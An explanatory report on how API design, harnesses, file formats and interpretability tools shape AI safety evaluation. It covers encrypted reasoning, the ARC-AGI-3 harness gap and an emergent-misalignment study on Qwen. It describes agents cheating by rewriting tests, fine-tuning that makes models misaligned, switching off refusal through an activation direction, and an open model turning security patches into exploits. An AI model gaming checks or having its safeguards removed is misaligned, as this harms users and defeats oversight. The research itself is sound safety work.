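A research team with full permission to use a model still depends on how the provider built its API. This matters most in tests of agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor or web browser. Between steps, an agent needs to remember what it has worked out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt that reasoning so that only they can read it, which rules out some experiments and makes scores harder to compare.

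### One agent task, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model cheats at programming. The team gives the model a buggy program and a test that the program fails, then asks the model to make the test pass. The model can fix the program or cheat by rewriting the test.

The harness sends the provider the task and a list of tools the model can call. The model does some reasoning that the team can't see, then replies with a tool call, such as a request to open a file. It can't open the file itself, so the harness opens it and sends back the contents as a tool result. The model reasons again and makes its next request, and this repeats until it gives a final answer.

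Each API request is independent, as OpenAI explains, so nothing carries over from the previous step unless the new request brings it back. The harness has copies of the messages, tool calls and results and can resend them, but it has no readable copy of the reasoning. If the model found at the third step that the bug was in the date-handling function, but didn't mention it in a message, it has to find the bug again at the fourth step unless the provider restores its earlier reasoning.

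### Reasoning that only the provider can read

OpenAI offers two ways to restore the reasoning state. In the first, OpenAI keeps the record on its servers, for 30 days by default, and the harness sends only the identifier of the previous response. In the second, the team turns storage off and OpenAI returns the reasoning as an encrypted item, which the harness stores and sends back with its next request.

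Anthropic uses the second arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each reply can contain a "thinking block" with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness has to return the block unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. The block may also contain a readable summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models leave it out unless the user asks for it. No setting returns the full reasoning as readable text. Several recent models may refuse if a user asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

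Google's Gemini models return encrypted "thought signatures" that serve the same purpose, according to Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. Mozilla.ai has an interest in the subject because it is building a product for people who want to avoid this dependence, but its account of OpenAI and Anthropic agrees with their documentation.

OpenAI removes encrypted reasoning from a request if the user switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes any reasoning that comes after an edited part of the conversation. Anthropic returns an error for such edits unless the user has chosen to drop the affected reasoning.

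Both companies introduced these rules to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a trick the company wants to block, in which a user edits the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents. On some models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic says this restriction also protects private information in leaked transcripts.

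Safety researchers also edit conversations, for different reasons. Suppose an agent has reached its twentieth step, and the team wants to know what it would have done if it had been told in its standing instructions that nobody would check its work. Those instructions come before all the reasoning, so changing them invalidates every encrypted item. The team has to start again from the first step, and the new run may never reach the same situation.

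Changing the tool result at step 20 causes much less trouble. The reasoning from before the edit survives, and the team would want the model to redo the later reasoning anyway. Researchers can therefore still branch a run at a chosen point, as long as they discard what followed.

For some models, Anthropic's rule on edits also depends on the account's age. On Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A team with a newer account that uses identical code to repeat an experiment run on an older account may therefore get an error, or a model that has lost part of its reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2, the rule applies to all accounts.

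### Compaction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its own reasoning counts towards the limit. A long agent run eventually exceeds it. The harness can then delete the oldest messages or use compaction, which replaces much of the history with something shorter.

OpenAI's servers can compact the history automatically when it reaches a length the user has set. They return an encrypted item that carries forward the important context and reasoning, which OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to an older description of OpenAI's separate compaction service, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, that service kept the user's messages word for word and replaced the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item.

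Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a block that contains a summary of the conversation. The API ignores everything before that block. Teams can also summarise the history with their own software. Inspect, UK AISI's testing tool, offers both this kind of summary and the providers' compaction.

Compaction can make an agent's misbehaviour hard to interpret. Suppose an agent opens a file at step 10 that contains the warning "do not change the tests", then changes them at step 200. The harness's log shows that the agent read the warning, but if OpenAI compacted the history in between, nobody outside the company can tell whether the warning was still in the model's context. The agent may have ignored the warning or no longer had access to it. These problems need different fixes, so a team testing obedience should repeat important rules after each compaction or use a summary it can read.

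### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The clearest measurements of how much retained reasoning matters come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability rather than safety, but losing earlier reasoning can affect results on any test with many steps.

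GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this largely to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

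OpenAI ran the benchmark's public games with the official harness and then with retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model. It did not score retained reasoning and compaction separately, so the experiment does not show which helped more. The leaderboard uses a different, semi-private set of games. The Decoder reported that 38.3% was higher than the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games.

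ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the encrypted reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks).

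| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

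The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps between the harnesses.

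The harness also changes the apparent effect of reasoning effort. Raising effort from low to maximum more than triples the score in the Standard harness but makes almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Outsiders can no longer check the bottom row through the public API, because OpenAI now rejects requests that set Astra's effort to "none".

It is easy to compare these scores without noticing that they come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning this difference. Astra's best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column, which makes the same mistake easy to repeat.

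### Choosing a harness

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives everyone the same test, and believes that a truly general AI should pass it. It also worries that scores from a harness built for a particular task partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which, with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

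That is a good reason to distrust harnesses made for particular games, but only a weak reason to object to retained reasoning, which contains no hints about any game. The human testers of ARC-AGI-3 could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. The Standard harness removes this advantage from the model by wiping its reasoning after each move, although the model can partly make up for it by writing better notes.

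The Provider Adapter has its own drawback, because each company designs its own context features. The difference between two models, each tested with its own company's settings, is then

difference with own settings = difference in the common harness + (gain of model A − gain of model B)

where each gain is how much a model's score rises when it uses its own company's settings. Suppose model A scores 40% in the common harness and 80% with its own settings, while model B scores 50% and 70%. B leads by ten points in the first comparison and A leads by ten in the second, because A gained 40 points and B gained 20. If an evaluator reports only the second comparison, readers can't tell how much of A's lead comes from the model and how much from its provider's software.

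Much of the gain may be possible without a company's private settings. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% on the leaderboard to 99.95%. ARC Prize does not appear to have verified this, and Strands Agents is promoting its own product. If the result is correct, researchers could get similar gains from software that anyone can inspect.

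Safety evaluators should choose a harness based on the question they want to answer. A common harness is best for ranking models. To learn how a product behaves, an evaluator should use the settings that customers get. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator should use the strongest available harness, since a determined attacker would use it too.

Testing a model in the wrong harness could leave it without safeguards it needs. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 80% of a set of hacking tasks. If memory matters as much in those tasks as in ARC-AGI-3, a model like Astra at maximum effort would score about 63% in a plain harness and not trigger the safeguards, even though customers using the provider's settings could get nearly 99% from it.

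François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told The Decoder that he could accept different settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". A report on a safety test should give the harness and its version, the number of runs, the model's tools and effort level, whether the model kept its reasoning, and how the harness shortened long histories. The log should record every compaction and every time the API dropped reasoning, so that others can see when the model was missing part of its history or reasoning. Recording this takes little work, because OpenAI's API reports why it removed an item and Anthropic's API reports which blocks it dropped after an edit.

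An evaluator with the resources should run both kinds of harness. A small gap between their scores would be reassuring, while a large one would mean that the score depends heavily on memory and that a better harness might raise it further.

### What common interfaces cover

Common interfaces reduce the programming needed to test several companies' models. The most widely copied is OpenAI's Chat Completions format, in which a request contains a list of messages, each labelled with its sender's role. Many other providers accept it, so a team running simple question-and-answer tests can often switch providers by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name. The format also covers tool calls, but the harness must keep track of the conversation.

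Chat Completions is a de facto standard, but OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends the newer Responses format for all new projects and reports that it improved results on a programming benchmark by 3% with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI still supports Chat Completions but does not allow tool calls through it with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so a harness that uses only Chat Completions cannot run an ordinary agent test on those models. Other companies can keep using the format, but they cannot make OpenAI offer its new models through it.

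The new format, Responses, also lacks a feature that some safety tests use. Chat Completions could return several answers to one prompt in a single request, but Responses returns only one, so a team that needs 1,600 samples of the same question has to send 1,600 requests.

The Open Responses specification defines a format, based on OpenAI's Responses API, that other suppliers can implement. It gives messages, tool calls and reasoning items a common structure. But it does not make encrypted contents readable, so two companies could follow it exactly and still be unable to use each other's encrypted reasoning.

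The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to its tools. A team can put its file editor behind an MCP server, a program that describes the available tools and runs them on request, and any compatible application can use it. Anthropic created MCP and later transferred it to a foundation, which brings it closer to an open standard than a format that one company controls. MCP does not cover the model's reasoning or memory. After compaction, for example, OpenAI keeps the label of an MCP server, but the user must supply the server's address and credentials again.

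Gateways such as LiteLLM accept requests in one format and translate them for many providers. This works well for messages and simple tool calls, though Kim found that projects with a gateway did not move away from retired models any earlier than others. Translation is harder where providers' features differ. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a case in which a program requests compaction in Anthropic's format and LiteLLM passes the request to OpenAI. OpenAI compacts the history, but LiteLLM's reply contains no compaction block, so the program sends the full history again at the next step and OpenAI compacts it again. The team pays for each compaction, and the model may continue from a slightly different version of the history each time.

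Gateways do not translate some features. LiteLLM's */responses/compact* lists OpenAI as the only provider for one kind of compaction. According to Bifrost's *Compact context*, that gateway supports compaction for OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and xAI, and returns an error for other providers. For research, an error is better than a silent omission because the team notices it.

### Moving an evaluation to another provider

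Suppose the team from the cheating experiment has run it on GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's Responses API and now wants to use Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows what happens to each part.

| Part of the evaluation | After the move | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, buggy programs and tests | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Software that runs the tools | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Check for altered tests | Unchanged | Nothing, because it examines only the final files |
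| Requests and replies | Rewritten | Convert OpenAI's items into Anthropic's messages and blocks, by hand or through a gateway |
| Memory between steps | Rewritten | Return thinking blocks unchanged instead of sending a response identifier |
| Forced tool calls | Redesigned | Let the model decide when to use a tool, because Opus 5.5 does not accept forced calls |
| Compaction and reasoning effort | Reconfigured | Choose new settings, since "high" effort need not mean the same amount of thinking |
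| Reasoning in unfinished runs | Lost | Start those runs again |
| Comparability of reasoning summaries | Lost | Avoid direct comparisons, because each company produces its own summaries |

A gateway could handle much of the work on requests and replies, but the team would still have to check that it returns Anthropic's thinking blocks intact. A missing block could lower the score without causing an obvious failure.

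The team could try to save its unfinished runs by giving Claude a written account of what GPT-6 Astra had done so far. Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* points out that this reconstructs the earlier reasoning rather than transferring it. In an evaluation, each run would also combine the work of two models, so evaluators would learn little about either.

Losing unfinished runs matters little for most tests, because the team can repeat an hour-long run. The loss is greater for tasks that last several days, or when a rare event took hundreds of runs to produce and the team wants to study how it would have continued. Teams should keep the encrypted items from such runs even though they can't read them. A provider that can still decrypt them could help with a later investigation, but it may be unable to recover reasoning that neither side saved.

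The encryption is a company's choice, not a technical necessity. OpenAI's own open-weight gpt-oss models give their raw reasoning to anyone who runs them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes this reasoning as meant for analysis and safety research. A team using gpt-oss can save the reasoning as plain text, edit it at any step and publish it for others to continue from.

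## Open-weight models and the tools for looking inside them

A team that downloads an open-weight model can read its activations, edit its reasoning and train it further without asking anyone. The team also has a fixed model to study. It can publish a checksum, a short code computed from every byte of the files, with its paper. Anyone whose copy produces the same checksum has the same weights, and doesn't need the statistical tests that Gao, Liang and Guestrin devised for models behind an API.

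Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, concludes from the loss of Codex that researchers should use open models wherever possible, because they can keep their own copies. This is good advice for judge models. A team that grades answers with an open model can store the judge with the answers, and doesn't have to regrade them when a vendor retires a model. The advice doesn't help a team studying ChatGPT, and Blankvoort accepts a limited role for research through APIs.

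Keeping a copy of a small model is cheap. The weights take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

so a model with 8 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, needs 16 gigabytes. The same formula gives much less comfortable answers for the largest models.

### How files store the weights

A model's weights are large arrays of numbers, which programmers call tensors. For years most people shared them as pickle files, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain code that Python runs when it loads the file, so anyone who opened a stranger's model risked running whatever code the stranger had put in it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes this risk as acceptable when the field was young, but not once sharing models had become central to it.

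Hugging Face designed the safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a text header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape, and where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is raw numbers. For example, a 1 × 16 × 256 array of 16-bit numbers holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so if it comes first, its data runs from position 0 to position 8,192. A program reads the header and copies the numbers from those positions, so a researcher who needs one layer of a huge model can load that layer alone. The file contains nothing to execute, as PyTorch explains in *Safetensors*.

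A format this simple is easy for other programmers to support, but early versions allowed programs to interpret the same file differently. In March 2023 the security company Trail of Bits audited the library for EleutherAI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports no high-severity flaws, but it does report that someone could add data after the last array without making the file invalid. An attacker could use this to build a file that two programs would load as different models. The header's text format caused a similar problem, because the official library rejected duplicate names while other readers might accept them. The format also had no version number. These findings describe the library as it was in March, and the auditors reviewed the fixes in April. They show that a matching checksum proves only that two teams have the same file, not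 that their software reads it in the same way.

In March 2026 Hugging Face transferred safetensors' trademark, code repository and governance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The format is now close to an open standard, although Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the day-to-day work.

GGUF is the other common format. The llama.cpp project, which runs language models on ordinary computers, introduced it in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. A GGUF file does have a version number. It also holds the tokenizer and other settings along with the weights, whereas a safetensors model usually comes with separate settings files.

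GGUF files often contain quantised weights, meaning weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits each, the 8 billion parameters above take 4 gigabytes instead of 16. The ggml project's specification allows these weights to differ from the original model's. A GGUF copy of Llama may therefore behave a little differently from Meta's release, so researchers should name the exact file they used in their papers.

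### What the weights file leaves out

Two teams with identical weights can get different results, because running a model also requires several other things. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, by NobodyWho, a company that makes software for running models locally, lists many of them.

Developers train conversational models on text in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A chat template is a small program that puts a user's message into that format. Google's Gemma 4 comes with a template of about 250 lines. If a team uses the wrong template, the model receives text unlike anything in its conversational training and may refuse more or less often than it should.

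The sampler, which picks each token from the model's probabilities, also has settings, and even their order matters. Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request. The next token starts a refusal with probability 0.6, starts a compliant answer with probability 0.3, and starts something else with probability 0.1. The team uses two common settings:

- A cutoff of 0.75 keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them one at a time until their probabilities reach at least 0.75.
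- A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If the software applies the cutoff first, both refusal and compliance remain possible, and the temperature then makes them 80% and 20% likely. If it applies the temperature first, refusal rises to 78%, which is enough to meet the cutoff alone, so the model always refuses. With the same weights and settings, the compliance rate is therefore 20% or zero depending on the order. NobodyWho notes that GGUF files can now record the order, but that many omit it and rely on llama.cpp's default.

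GGUF still has no standard way to describe how a model writes its tool calls. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 write them differently, so programmers have to add code to each serving program when a model comes out. Until they do, a harness may not recognise the calls, and a safety test could record an agent as harmless when the software had failed to carry out its calls. Most GGUF files also lack the marker that separates a model's reasoning from its answer. A judge might then read the reasoning as part of the answer, and count a model as harmful because it considered a request before refusing it.

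Numerical precision, the serving software's version and the hardware can also change results. A researcher who wants others to be able to repeat an experiment should save the template, sampler settings and serving software with the weights. These are small compared with the weights and are available for an open model, but someone who rents the model from a host usually can't see them.

### Reading and changing activations

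Most interpretability software relies on hooks, which are pieces of the researcher's code that run whenever the model's computation reaches a chosen point and can copy or replace the activations there. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the" and a hook sets three neurons in one of its middle layers to 10. The model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

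Researchers can write hooks directly in PyTorch, but every model family names and arranges its components differently, so code for Llama doesn't run on Qwen. The open-source library TransformerLens gives the components common names. Earlier versions did this by reimplementing every architecture. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), adding each new architecture therefore took a lot of work, and any difference from the original code could cause bugs. Support for new models fell behind the field.

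TransformerLens 3.0, which Larson released in April 2026, runs Hugging Face's own code for each model inside an adapter. The library's *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires each adapter to include the model's basic settings, a map from its component names to the common ones, and rules for reshaping its weights. Automated checks compare the result with the original model's output. The library's coverage grew from roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0 to 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

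This makes new models easier to add but also makes TransformerLens depend more on one company's library. If Hugging Face rearranges its code for a model, someone may have to repair the adapter.

TransformerLens 3.0 can also change a result even when the model stays the same. Older versions adjusted the weights on loading, for example by centring some of them around zero, which makes the internals easier to analyse and should not change the model's answers. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. The TransformerLens developers call this the biggest change in behaviour. A team that reruns an old analysis without turning the processing back on may get different internal values from the same model and could mistake this for a failed replication.

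TransformerLens is less helpful with very large models because its new version does not yet have a settled way to split one model across several processors. NNsight lets a researcher hook any component of any PyTorch model, so a new architecture needs no adapter, but the researcher has to rewrite the experiment to use the new model's component names.

NNsight also separates the experiment from the machine that runs it. It first turns the researcher's code into an "intervention graph", a list of which activations to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results. The researcher can run this graph locally or, by changing one setting, send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric. The Fabric keeps large models loaded, inserts the graph into the model's computation, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. This lets many people share one copy of a model. The graph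 is also a plain file, so a team can publish an experiment that others can run.

NNsight lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models that the Fabric hosts. A researcher who needs another large model has to persuade the Fabric's operators to host it or find the hardware to run it. For those who have the hardware, *vLLM-Lens* adds activation tools to vLLM, a popular program for running models at high speed. In its developers' benchmark, *vLLM-Lens* was about 20% slower than vLLM alone. They acknowledge that this result may be biased because they tuned *vLLM-Lens* on the same computer cluster they used for the benchmark.

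These tools address a gap between the models that researchers study and the best open models available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and compared the models studied by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering is part of the reason, since a 530-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of processor memory just to load. Some researchers may also have preferred small models because they are easier to understand.

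Other tools let researchers share what they have found inside a model. Neuronpedia is a public website where people browse and label features, patterns of activation that seem to stand for a concept such as a city or an insult. The open-source library circuit-tracer draws circuits, diagrams of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Supporting a new model in either tool takes more than an adapter, because someone has to train an additional network that breaks that model's activations into features. The features of one Llama model do not carry over to the next, even if the architecture is the same.

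### Emergent misalignment in a small open model

Research on emergent misalignment shows the benefit of access to weights. Betley and colleagues could train GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's service and question the resulting model, but they could not see what had changed inside it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) showed that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports produces the same effect. It also showed that the effect can arise when training adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a defect in order to study that defect.

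Other researchers could then build on the datasets. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used them to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, each on a different kind of bad advice. They asked each copy 168 questions on other topics, eight times each, and had a DeepSeek model grade the answers. The medical copy gave coherent but misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

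Haseeb and Tahir wanted to know whether the same parts of the model were responsible in all three. They looked at attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words. They began by averaging each copy's activations over 50 misaligned answers and over 50 aligned answers to the same prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that roughly represents misalignment. They then took the original model, replaced the output of one head with the same head's output from a misaligned copy, and measured

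effect of the head = similarity to the direction after the swap − similarity before

They did this for 368 heads in each copy and listed the five with the largest effects. Three heads appeared on all three lists. If each list were drawn at random, all three would share even one head only about once in a thousand tries. But the copies all started from the same model, and some heads may respond strongly to any training.

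A high score on this measure does not prove that a head causes misaligned answers. To test for causation, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model while the copy was answering. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
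|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. In a copy of the model trained on good medical advice, the same swap barely changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers, so these heads do not seem to matter in the same way after harmless training.

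The table uses only nine prompts with 16 answers each, which is why its starting rates differ from those on the 168 questions. For the medical copy, the advantage over random heads could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. All the answers used to find the direction came from the medical copy, which may have made the three copies look more alike than they are. The financial and sports results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they concern one small model. Anyone with a single good graphics card could repeat the work on another small model, but nobody outside OpenAI could do it on GPT-4o.

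### From open models to closed ones

Broad findings about behaviour seem to carry over fairly well between open and closed models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on wrong advice about health and personal finance misaligned GPT-4o. Similar data had the same kind of effect on the small Qwen model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, training on insecure code affected both the GPT and the Qwen models. These results can't be used to predict the rate of misalignment in a closed model from the rate in an open one, because the studies used different questions, judges and training methods.

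Findings about particular components of Qwen do not carry over to GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's design, and head 1 in layer 21 of Qwen has no known counterpart there. The more general claim that different kinds of bad advice work through the same few components might carry over.

Outsiders can sometimes test such a claim indirectly. If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice cause misalignment through the same mechanism, then retraining a model to give good medical advice should also reduce misalignment that came from financial advice. A team could check that on a closed model with only fine-tuning access. Working out the mechanism on open weights and then testing a prediction about behaviour through the API is probably the best way to combine the two kinds of model. OpenAI's decision to end fine-tuning removes one of the few places to run such tests.

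Open models are also less capable than the best closed ones, so they may lack the behaviour that a researcher wants to study. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

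A four-month lag is short compared with the ten months a study may take from first experiment to publication. By the time a paper about a new ability in a closed model appears, an open model may well have the same ability, and other researchers can study it there.

The true lag may be longer, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since an earlier Epoch estimate of three months. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often rent open models from third parties that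 may serve them badly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, adds that indexes like Epoch's use simple harnesses, while developers train coding models to work inside more elaborate ones.

The four-month lag is best treated as an average over many skills. Safety researchers studying hacking or long agent tasks may have to wait twice as long for a comparable open model.

### The hardware for the largest models

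The open models closest to the frontier are the hardest to run. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 5.6 terabytes and require 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits, they take up 1.4 terabytes and require 18. At about $25,000 for an Nvidia H100, the price Solaiman and colleagues found in early 2025, the processors would cost $1.75 million for the 16-bit version and $450,000 for the 4-bit version. These figures exclude servers and the extra memory the model needs while running.

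Few university groups can pay this. They can pay a host per request to use Kimi K3, but the host usually returns only text, and it can withdraw the model, as Sarkar found. In practice, the largest open models give most researchers an archive copy and a choice of hosts. Most work on activations uses smaller models.

Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year. A group with modest hardware can therefore study most abilities eventually, but it must wait about a year even for those that matter right away.

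### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that their release is permanent. OpenAI can close an abuser's account or add a filter to GPT-6 Astra, but Moonshot can do neither for a copy of Kimi on someone else's computer. The US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 worked within hours because Anthropic controlled every copy. A similar order could not have shut off copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

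Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Haseeb and Tahir needed fewer than 400 training steps to make Qwen give misaligned answers, and someone could train away refusals in the same way. They also cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal. This finding helps safety researchers explain how refusal works, but anyone with the weights can also use it to switch refusal off.

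In a report dated 29 October 2026, Epoch describes giving Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Attackers who run such a model on their own computers don't need to fear that a provider will notice.

Defenders of open weights mostly accept that the risk exists. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others signed a letter against broad restrictions. Business Standard reports that the signatories conceded that developers have limited control after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued for targeted safeguards instead, and said that open models improve safety because more people can test them and find their flaws. Several signatories sell chips, computing or services that benefit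 from open models, but their argument about testing is sound, though limited. For example, Epoch used an open model in its experiment to show that software makers should shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The argument gives less support for releasing the most dangerous models, because most interpretability research uses small ones. The emergent misalignment work needed a model with only 3 billion parameters. A developer could withhold a model that is unusually good at hacking, or release its weights a year later, without hindering this kind of research much. Doing so would hinder studies of abilities that only the largest models have, but a service like the Fabric could give researchers those models' activations without handing out the weights, if developers agreed to host their models there.

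### A small number of suppliers

Researchers can keep using weights they have already saved, but they also need new models, and for those they depend on a few companies continuing to release them. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all Chinese companies, made most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's May 2026 data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the stronger American entries, scored 140.8, compared with 151.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. That difference of about 11 points is larger than the average gap between open and closed models. An institute that cannot use Chinese models, for legal or security reasons, is therefore much further behind the frontier than the four months Epoch reports.

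Meta was once the main American supplier of open-weight models, and its Llama models appear throughout the research described here. It released its April 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, only through an API, but later published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which Superlinked's *Release Notes* (2026) lists among the models that customers can run on their own machines. Chinese companies also keep the weights of some models private. Alibaba built its reputation among researchers on open Qwen models, but it offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

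If these companies stopped publishing weights, existing experiments would still run, whereas experiments on a closed model break when its provider retires it. But researchers would be left studying models that resembled the deployed ones less each year. An open file format such as safetensors lets anyone read published weights, but it doesn't prevent this problem, because only a company with a very large budget can train a model worth studying.

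### Fully open models

Researchers can use open weights to see what a model computes, but they usually need the training data to find out why it learned to compute that. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known model whose developer publishes the training data, the training code and copies of the model saved during training, along with the weights.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
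|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test years later | Only if the provider still offers the model | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Read and change activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Find out when in training a behaviour appeared | No | Rarely | Yes, from the saved copies |
| Train the model again without some of its data | No | No | Yes, if the team can afford it |

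Researchers can answer some questions about emergent misalignment only if they have the pretraining data (the last column). One possible explanation is that this data contains many texts in which malicious characters give careless or malicious advice, so fine-tuning a model on bad advice makes it act like one of them. With OLMo, a researcher could search for such texts, train a new model without them, and see whether fine-tuning on bad medical advice still has the same broad effect. Researchers can't run this test on Qwen because Alibaba has not published its pretraining data.

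The cost of that experiment depends on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about three and a half days, so a university group could easily train one version with the suspect texts and one without. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens would take the same processor about 91 years. Researchers can split that work among many processors, but few could afford to train both versions.

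Few organisations make fully open models, and these models tend to be less capable than the best open-weight ones. They suit questions about how training shapes behaviour, provided the behaviour appears in small models. TransformerLens has an adapter for OLMo, so a team can move an analysis from Qwen to OLMo without rewriting much of its code. The team would still have to find the relevant attention heads again.

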